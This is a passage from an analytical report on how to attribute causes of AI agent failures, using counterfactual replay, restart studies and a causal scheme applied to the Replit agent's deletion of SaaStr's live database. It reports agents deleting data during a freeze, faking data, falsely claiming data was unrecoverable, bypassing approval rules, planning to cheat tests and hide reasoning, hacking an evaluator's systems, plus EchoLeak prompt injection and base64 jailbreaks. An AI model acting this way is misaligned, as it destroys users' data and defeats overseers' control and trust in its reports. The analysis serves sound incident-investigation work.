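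The rule also depends on what an ideal agent would have done, which is easier to judge once you know how the run ended. An early departure from the ideal may also do no harm. Bi and colleagues point out that capable agents often repair early mistakes, so AgentScope selects the failure whose consequences best explain the outcome, even if it wasn't the first. This avoids blaming trivial slips, but it favours obvious errors over the less noticeable ones that led to them.

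Naming one step as "the" root cause leaves out the other causes. The agent paid the invoice twice because the message was unclear, because it assumed that the payment had failed, and because nobody had switched on the duplicate check. The earliest cause, the missing check, came before the run and so isn't a step in the trace. In their AgentOps survey, Wang and colleagues call the Who&When definition quite limited for a similar reason, since faults can also arise before a run, for instance in the prompt, or go unnoticed after a run that appeared to succeed.

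According to *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the MP-Bench benchmark accepts several plausible steps as the cause of a failure. This is fairer to judges who pick a defensible step, but it doesn't show how those steps are connected.

### Running the case again

Counterfactual replay tests a possible cause of an error. The investigator restores the agent to a point just before the error, changes only the suspected cause, reruns the agent many times and compares the failure rates with and without the change.

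Suppose the investigator restores the bill-paying agent to the moment before the time-out message and lets it continue 100 times. It pays the bill twice in 40 of the runs. She then rewords the message to say that the payment is still being processed, changes nothing else and runs it another 100 times. It pays the bill twice in 10 of these runs. The unclear message raised the failure rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 41.

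This is better evidence than the association rules in bug reports. The investigator chose which runs got the unclear message, so a third factor such as heavy traffic can't explain why the message and the failure occurred together.

This result still doesn't prove that the message caused the original double payment. The agent pays twice in 10 runs out of 100 even with the clearer message, so up to 10 of the 40 failures with the unclear message might have happened anyway. At least 30 of the 40, or three in four, would not have happened without the unclear message. So if the original run was typical, the message was probably a cause.

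A small number of reruns can easily mislead. If one set of ten runs has four failures and another has one, the failure rates differ by 30 percentage points, but chance alone would split five failures at least this unevenly about three times in ten.

Replay can also show whether two causes were both necessary or each sufficient alone, which CREAM's links don't show. If the failures fall from 40 to 10 whether the investigator rewords the message or switches on the duplicate check, either repair is enough. If they stay at 40 after each repair alone and fall only after both, she has to make both.

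*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a published comparison of this kind. In ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark, coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. They failed on 41 per cent of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, and on 64 per cent when they started from the code left by earlier repairs.

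Other work tests single steps:

- *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its only validation is on two artificial cases with known causes.
- *CausalFlow* (2026) has an LLM propose several corrections to a step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if any correction leads to success. This is too generous when agents behave randomly. If an agent has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding whenever it reruns from some step, five useless corrections will produce at least one success 41 per cent of the time.
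- Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, works in the other direction. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, its designers inserted one error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases where the run then failed. They know what they changed in each case, but real failures often have more than one cause.

### What restarts show about the labels

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used restarts to check whether labelled mistakes had actually cost the agent anything. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent and restarted it from many points in each, about 331 times per run. This gave them V(h_t), the agent's chance of success if it continues from its history h after step t. The loss at a step is the drop in that chance:

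Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

If an agent starts with a 60 per cent chance of success and fails, the drops in that chance, minus any recoveries, add up to 60 points. The drops may all occur at one step or be spread over twenty. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so there is no good way to pick one decisive step in those runs.

Four LLM judges had meanwhile read the runs and marked the first mistake. They gave 162 labels and answered "no mistake" 26 times.

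| Where the label fell | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest drop | 67 |
| At the largest drop | 7 |
| After it, while the agent could still succeed | 45 |
| After the agent had almost no chance left | 43 |

For 107 of the labels (66 per cent), the chance of success didn't fall at the marked step. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also found mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs. A human annotator's labels were only somewhat better. Shen and colleagues tested ten of them and found no drop at five.

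The largest drop in success rate usually came early, at or before the agent's first edit to the code in 35 of the 47 runs. In one run, the agent did an ordinary file search at step 6 and then turned to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before the search and in none from after it.

These results cast doubt on the benchmarks as well as the judges. For example, the annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) didn't test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently either, and they could see three LLMs' answers while labeling. A judge that matches such labels may only have learned to read logs the way the annotators did.

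Estimates from restarts can also be wrong. In simulations, Shen and colleagues found that their full procedure picked out the exact step with the largest drop only 28 per cent of the time. With only 16 restarts on each side of a labelled step, a real drop of ten points could easily look like no drop. And if the agent's chance of success was already near zero before the labelled step, that step can't show much of a drop, even if it was a serious mistake.

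A drop also shows where the agent went wrong, but not why. After finding the file search at step 6, the investigator still has to find out what led the agent to the wrong class. The cause could be a misleading name, a vague bug report or something the agent had read earlier.

### Replays that differ from the original

A rerun is informative only if the investigator has restored the original situation. Shen and colleagues repeated the recorded commands and dropped any run whose results didn't match. They lost about a quarter of their runs, mostly because programs printed values that change every time. Agents that deal with live websites or people would presumably be much harder to replay.

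Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that restoring a snapshot can give consistent results without reproducing the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random, restored each one five times and continued with a fixed set of actions, without a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator that determined when a tool would fail. Once they restored that too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

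The final grade was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. An investigator can catch it by replaying the case once, unchanged, and comparing the replay with the original. For a comparison of failure rates, the reruns needn't match the original step by step, but tools should fail about as often as in the original.

Changing only the agent's history can also make it inconsistent with the agent's environment. If an agent deleted a file and the investigator edits the deletion out of the transcript, the restored agent will look for a file that isn't there. The investigator has to restore the file as well, or start from before the deletion.

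### The agent's own explanation

When the bill-paying agent writes that the first payment probably failed, the investigator has something like a witness statement. It suggests a cause to test and may be true, but it comes from the same model that made the mistake.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, measured how often models' stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answer. They asked models the same questions with and without a hint at an answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. They tested older models on exam-style questions, not on long tasks with tools, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. But an investigator can't rule out a cause just because the agent never mentioned it.

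An agent does not always act on what it writes. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues cite research in which LLMs frequently chose actions that contradicted their earlier reasoning.

An agent's silence about an error is also weak evidence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a 2026 experiment, *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models corrected these claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared as their own reasoning. A model that lets its own wrong claim stand may therefore still be able to recognise it as wrong.

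Even a wrong belief that the agent states may not have caused the failure. The GPT-6 judges in the restart study tended to mark the step where the agent set out a wrong diagnosis in full, and they marked such steps in successful runs too. Sometimes the investigator can't read the agent's reasoning, because many companies hide it. The Scale AI researchers acknowledge in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* that the true cause may lie in the hidden reasoning, and they claim only to explain the observable record.

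Investigators sometimes have to infer a motive from such records. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The research organisation METR published an investigation the following month, after investigators had recovered more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Messages that agents send one another while working are probably better evidence than their later explanations, because other agents act on the messages. But the messages are still the agents' own testimony, so METR was right to qualify its conclusion with "seemed".

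## A linked scheme for AI agents, tried on one failure

The published proposal closest to a CREAM for AI agents comes from Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They start from methods that investigators use for human error in fields such as aviation, and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. They name HFACS as an example of such a method but don't mention CREAM. They sort causes into three groups:

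| Group | Where the causes lie | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, scaffold | Feedback that rewarded flattery; a scaffold that doesn't filter malicious text |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the available information | Vague instructions; a tool that hides its error messages |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | Overlooking a relevant fact; sending a badly formed command |

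As in CREAM, the search for causes goes beyond whoever acted last. Ezell and colleagues trace cognitive errors, which come closest to the harm, back to system and contextual factors. They also treat the categories as hypotheses that an investigator has to test.

The main difference from CREAM is that the framework links only its three groups, in a diagram, and not the individual factors. The appendix lists 17 system factors, 12 contextual factors and 17 cognitive errors. If an agent overlooked a fact, all 29 system and contextual factors are possible causes, whereas CREAM's table for a missed observation lists nine.

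The framework also has no separate list of error modes. Ezell and colleagues describe cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's behaviour. Some are observable, since a trace shows whether an agent took an action, but "failure to notice" something is a conclusion about why the agent behaved as it did. Their list of cognitive errors therefore mixes the forms of errors with their causes, as Reason's list of human errors did.

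The scheme also has no group for organisations. Training and design choices count as system factors, but a manager who approved an agent's plan without reading it doesn't fit anywhere. The main text mentions agents with more access to tools than they need, but the longer list in the appendix leaves this out.

### What evidence each group needs

Ezell and colleagues are more specific than CREAM about evidence. They match each kind of record to the groups of causes it can help identify:

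| Record | Groups |
|---|---|
| The user's prompts, and information from outside such as web pages | Contextual |
| Logs from parts of the scaffold, system documentation, records of changes | System |
| The model's reasoning, responses and actions, with their times | All three |
| Each tool's version, permissions, errors and state | Contextual |

The first row seems too narrow. To tell whether an agent overlooked a fact, an investigator has to check that the fact was in its input, so prompts and web pages are also evidence about cognitive errors.

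The records also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days in 2025, and that some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. They want developers to keep complete logs for an initial period and to extend that period when an incident needs investigating.

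Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the agent reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues find a factor in each group: the scaffold didn't catch the hidden text, the agent could read an email from an attacker, and the model followed the instructions. But they can't tell from that information whether the model failed to distinguish the email from a request by the user, or distinguished them and complied anyway. In the first case, Microsoft might mark outside text more clearly. In the second, it would need to change how the model responds to text it already distinguishes from the user's requests.

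### Error modes for software actions

The adaptation that follows is a new construction, not a published method, and nobody has tested it. It takes its structure from CREAM and some of its causes from Ezell and colleagues. It has five error modes, with examples here from an agent that handles a shop's orders:

| Error mode | Closest mode in CREAM | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Timing | The agent refunds a customer before the goods come back |
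| Repetition | Sequence | It orders the same stock twice |
| Wrong object | Object | It cancels the order of another customer with the same surname |
| Excessive scope | Distance | It has to cancel one order and cancels all of that day's orders |
| Skipped step | Sequence | It pays a large refund without the approval that the shop's rules require |

The scheme drops force, speed and direction because they rarely describe a software command. Excessive scope, the least physical of the five error modes, can be judged only against what the agent was allowed to do, so the analyst should write down the instruction or permission that set the limit.

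All five modes share one list of causes, as in DREAM, because skipped steps and excessive scope are often hard to separate.

### Causes and links

CREAM's three sources of causes become the model, the tools and scaffold, and the organisations around them. The organisations include the developer, the deployer who puts the agent to work, and the people who supervise it. An agent can have two developers if one company trains the model and another builds an agent around it.

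| Effect | Possible cause | Evidence that would support the link in a particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Any error mode | Wrong belief (model) | The agent acts on a false claim, and errs less often in reruns with the claim corrected |
| Any error mode | Underweighted instruction (model) | The instruction was in the input, and repeating it just before the action makes the error rarer |
| Any error mode | Unwanted goal (model) | Over many runs, the agent takes steps that serve this goal and do nothing for its task |
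| Any error mode | Access beyond the task (tools) | The settings allowed the action, and the task didn't require it |
| Wrong belief | Misleading tool output (tools) | The output comes before the false claim, and clearer output makes the claim rarer |
| Wrong belief | Missing information (scaffold) | The fact appears nowhere in what the model received |
| Wrong belief | Copied error (scaffold) | Another agent made the same false claim earlier in a message this agent read |
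| Underweighted instruction | Planted text (tools) | The agent read the text, and follows its instructions properly in reruns without it |
| Underweighted instruction or unwanted goal | Training incentives (developer) | Training records show rewards for such behaviour, and a model trained without them behaves better |
| Access beyond the task | Unsafe configuration (developer or deployer) | Records show who granted the access or chose the default |
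| Missing information | Gap in documents or instructions (any organisation) | Somebody had the information and didn't give it to the agent |

Several entries rely on counterfactual replay. The table is far too short for real use. It allows only twelve chains from an error mode, while DREAM 3.2 allows 499 chains of up to three links.

"Wrong belief" means only that the agent's words and actions fit a false claim. "Underweighted instruction" means only that an instruction reached the model but had too little effect on what it did. The analyst can use both terms without deciding what, if anything, the model experiences.

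### What had to go and what had to be added

Fatigue, alcohol, ambient temperature and working hours do not apply to a model. A long session can fill a model's context window, but an analyst who suspects this should check what the context contained rather than call it fatigue. Fatigue still belongs in the scheme because it can affect supervisors. The user in the case below had worked with his agent for more than 100 hours in nine days, although nobody has suggested that this contributed to the failure.

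CREAM has no counterpart to training incentives, because it was designed for human operators, who don't learn their jobs through millions of rewarded responses. In April 2025, as Ezell and colleagues recount, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together caused the problem. Outsiders can't see the training records that would confirm this. Even if they could, a table that links categories in pairs couldn't show that only the combination was harmful.

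Planted text needs its own category because an agent reads instructions and ordinary information through the same channel. Copied errors matter because they can look like independent confirmation. If one agent misreads an invoice and three others repeat the amount, an investigator might count four independent readings instead of one.

Unwanted goals are the largest departure from CREAM, which assumes the person was trying to do the job. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which one of OpenAI's agents planned, in its written reasoning, to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests of its program. The same research found that penalising models for such reasoning could lead them to hide it. If an analyst finds no unwanted goal in an agent's reasoning, training may have taught the agent to hide one.

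### The deletion at SaaStr

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app by giving instructions to Replit's coding agent. According to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained on 17 July that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and reports. The next day he announced that it had deleted his production database, which held the app's live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

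He had told the agent to change nothing. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that an instruction file in the project also required the agent to show each proposed change and get permission first.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while working in the development environment, where programmers try out changes. Replit used one database for previews, testing and live data. SaaStr admits that this arrangement hadn't occurred to the people building the app.

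The agent also falsely told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Replit (2025) had announced a feature called "time travel" in May, and The Stack quotes Replit's documentation as saying that a rollback covers database changes. Masad attributed the error to the agent lacking the proper internal documents. The data was recovered. Fortune reports that Lemkin did this manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

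Nobody has publicly established which action deleted the data. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes screenshots in which the agent first tells Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it. The agent then admits to running the command db:push without permission, and says it did so because it saw the empty database and panicked. It adds that the command seemed safe because Drizzle, a program for managing the database's structure, had reported "No changes detected".

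These statements are inconsistent. If the database was already empty, that command can't have emptied it, and if Drizzle found nothing to change, the command should have done nothing. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that push commands change a database to match the structure described in the program's code, and delete any data that no longer fits. An earlier push could have emptied the tables, or the agent could have given the wrong order of events. NDTV quotes Masad promising a postmortem to find out exactly what happened, but neither he nor Lemkin appears to have published a full trace.

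### The case in flat labels

Two public collections have already labelled the deletion. *Incident 1152*, in the AI Incident Database, has labels that software assigned from a taxonomy developed at MIT. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) has the OECD's labels and an AI-written summary. The last row of the table is a new coding that uses the failure modes from Wang and colleagues' study of 695 incidents.

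| Scheme | Labels |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Lack of capability or robustness; main cause AI; after deployment; unintentional |
| OECD | Economic and reputational harm; harm to business; content generation and chatbots; five AI principles, including safety and accountability |
| Wang and colleagues | Boundary violation; insufficient control |

Boundary violation fits because the agent went beyond what Lemkin had delegated. Insufficient control fits because he had no way to enforce the freeze. Neither label refers to the shared database.

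The OECD's summary also contains mistakes that affect the search for causes. It describes the data loss as permanent, but the data was recovered. It also says that the agent made up data to cover up the deletion, but Lemkin had complained about fake data the day before he reported the deletion. An investigator who relied on the summary would try to explain why the agent concealed its mistake, though the fake data probably had a different cause.

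### The case as a causal chart

The error mode is excessive scope, since the agent deleted live data when it wasn't allowed to change anything. "Skipped step" would fit nearly as well, because the agent didn't ask first. "Wrong object" doesn't fit, because it would suggest that the agent meant to change a separate test database, and there wasn't one.

```
Excessive scope (the agent deleted live data during a freeze)
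├── Access beyond the task (it could change live data)
│   └── Unsafe configuration (one database for everything)   [nothing listed]
├── Underweighted instruction (the freeze)                   [nothing relevant]
└── Wrong belief (that the command was safe)
    └── Misleading tool output ("No changes detected")       [nothing listed]
```

The agent's claim that nobody could restore the data needs its own chart, because it came after the deletion and had different causes. None of the five error modes fits it, since a false statement is not late or repeated and doesn't act on the wrong object. The scheme therefore needs a sixth mode, "false report".

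```
False report (the agent said nobody could restore the data)
└── Wrong belief (that rollback was impossible)
    └── Missing information (about Replit's rollback feature)
        └── Gap in documents (Replit hadn't supplied them)   [nothing listed]
```

The two charts contain eight links, and the public evidence for them is uneven:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion ← access to live data | Masad and Lemkin both say that the agent deleted production data | Supported |
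| Access ← shared database | Lemkin and heise online describe it, and Replit's first repair was to separate the databases | Supported |
| Deletion ← underweighted instruction | Lemkin gave the instruction, but nobody has shown that it was in the model's input at that moment | Guess |
| Deletion ← belief that the command was safe | The agent's own account | Guess |
| That belief ← Drizzle's message | The agent's own account | Guess |
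| False report ← belief that rollback was impossible | It fits Masad's explanation, but the agent's reasoning isn't public | Plausible |
| That belief ← missing information | Masad and Lemkin both say the agent lacked the documents | Plausible |
| Missing information ← documents not supplied | Masad says so, and Replit promised to supply them | Supported |

The branch about access is the strongest because it doesn't depend on which command deleted the live data. If the agent had been unable to change that data, no command it ran could have deleted it. The branch about Drizzle explains the deletion only if db:push caused it, which the agent's statements make doubtful.

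Those statements are also poor evidence, because the agent accepted the accusations put to it. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database without permission during a freeze. It agreed, listed its offences, and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100 when he asked for a score. An analyst who used DREAM's tables unchanged might also take the agent's "panic" literally and record psychological stress.

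The scheme has no place for the choice of model, which is another possible cause. According to heise online, Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4, partly to save money. Somebody with the original files could rerun the session with both models and compare how often each one broke the freeze. If Sonnet 4 broke it more often, the table would need a link from "any error mode" to the choice of model.

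### Which repairs each version suggests

"Lack of capability or robustness" suggests a better model, and "insufficient control" suggests giving users better controls. Both would be reasonable, but neither tells an engineer what to change on Monday morning. The charts are more specific, and they also show which repairs would have helped with which problem:

| Repair | Would it have prevented the deletion? | Would it have helped Lemkin restore the data? |
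|---|---|---|
| Separate databases for development and live use | Yes, if the agent could change only the first | No |
| A mode in which the agent can only plan | Only if Lemkin had been using it at the time | No |
| Access to Replit's documentation | Probably not | Probably |
| A freeze that blocks every change to the database | Yes | No |

Replit announced the first three within days. In its later documentation, users check their production database by asking the agent for a read-only query. SaaStr pointed out that a planning mode wouldn't truly enforce a freeze, and called for controls that an agent can't bypass. For this one accident, the charts mainly organise what the people involved had already worked out without them.

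The links would be more useful for comparing accidents. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. In that case, in the PocketOS deletion and at SaaStr, the agent had access beyond its task, but for a different reason each time:

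| Case | Why the agent had too much access | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Testing and live use shared one database | Separate them |
| Kiro | The agent inherited an engineer's access | Give agents their own, narrower permissions |
| PocketOS | A token for managing web domains also controlled the live system | Issue tokens that do one job |

A count of boundary violations would hide these differences.

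Incidents with similar headlines can differ even more. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Code deleted a website's production systems and backups during a server migration. The site's owner needed backups that the agent couldn't reach. Better documentation about restoring data would have been little use to him if no backups were left.

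### Effort and false precision

Software labelled the SaaStr case for the AI Incident Database, and an analyst can assign two of the twelve failure modes after reading one news report. Using the charts on this case takes more work than most incidents justify, because the analyst has to compare the accounts of Lemkin, Masad and several journalists, and notice that the agent's explanation contradicts itself.

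A chart can also make weak evidence look strong. Only three of the eight links have good public support, yet all eight look the same. If somebody combined a hundred such charts, "misleading tool output" might appear to be a leading cause of deleted databases just because agents often mention it when users demand an explanation. The safest remedy is to leave guesses out of any count. In the SaaStr case, that would remove three of the five links in the deletion chart but keep the shared database.

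Flat labels can mislead too. The AI Incident Database's field for the main cause contains only "AI", which names the agent as the cause before anyone has asked why it had access to live data. But readers can see that this label is vague, whereas a wrong chart looks like the result of an investigation.

### Whether the model belongs in the chart

Madden argues that when agents wipe databases, the fault lies with the tools, not the agents. He says that warnings don't work on agents because the message that blocks a dangerous command often includes the option that overrides the block. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because the project's settings pointed to the production database and the tool didn't check for this. Madden works for Prisma, which sells database services and wrote the safer tool he recommends, so he has a reason to blame the older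 ones.

He is right that error messages should have their own link, from a suggested override to excessive scope. The scheme above would miss this cause because the message is accurate and so doesn't mislead the agent. But he also concedes that no tool can stop an agent with a database password from connecting directly and running any command, so the model's behavior still matters. If one model overrides the warning in half of its reruns and another never does, the choice of model helps explain the damage, even if a better tool would have prevented it.

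### Models change faster than tables

Researchers didn't check DREAM's links against the literature until it was six years old. They would have to check a table for AI agents sooner, because developers would replace the models many times in six years, and a link that holds for one model may fail for its successor. For example, moving an instruction closer to the action might help a great deal with one model but make no difference with the next.

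Engineers can replay an agent's run, so they can check links much faster than DREAM's designers could. Testing ten links would take 2,000 runs, with 100 runs per link that include the suspected cause and 100 that don't. But the results would cover only one model and one task, and testing training incentives this way would require training another model. Engineers could also look for candidate links in recent bug reports, as Shah and colleagues did.

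The objection applies mainly to causes inside the model. An agent without write access to live data can't delete it, whichever model it runs on. Links about access and configuration should stay valid longer, although a particular configuration can disappear quickly, as Replit's shared database did. It would make sense to publish the two kinds of link separately, and to put a model version and a test date on every link about the model.

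### Whether human categories describe a model

Ezell and colleagues say that their cognitive categories don't imply a human-like mental state, and that the cognitive science of AI agents is still young. But the categories can mislead, as one of their examples shows. Some models refuse a harmful request in plain English but comply when it arrives in base64, a simple text encoding. Ezell and colleagues classify this as a failure of understanding, because the model doesn't recognise the encoded request as malicious.

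But a model that carries out the request has evidently decoded it. Another explanation is that its developers trained it to refuse harmful requests in ordinary language, and the training didn't carry over to encoded ones. Their list also has a category for this, under learning methods. The two explanations lead to different repairs. The first suggests teaching the model to read better, but it already reads well enough to comply. "Failure of understanding" sounds like a cause because it would explain the mistake of a person who misread a letter.

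The same problem arises with the freeze at SaaStr. If a human programmer had broken it, an investigator would ask whether he forgot the instruction, misunderstood it or decided to ignore it, and each answer would fit other things we know about people. Nobody knows whether these are different processes in a model. An investigator can check whether the instruction was in the model's input, and whether the agent obeys it more often when it is repeated just before the command.

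Categories for the model should therefore closely match what such tests can show. "The instruction was absent from the input" and "the instruction was present but had more effect when repeated" are clumsier than "forgot" and "ignored", but two analysts could check them against the same files. If no test separates two categories, the table should list them as one, even if CREAM separates the equivalent human categories.
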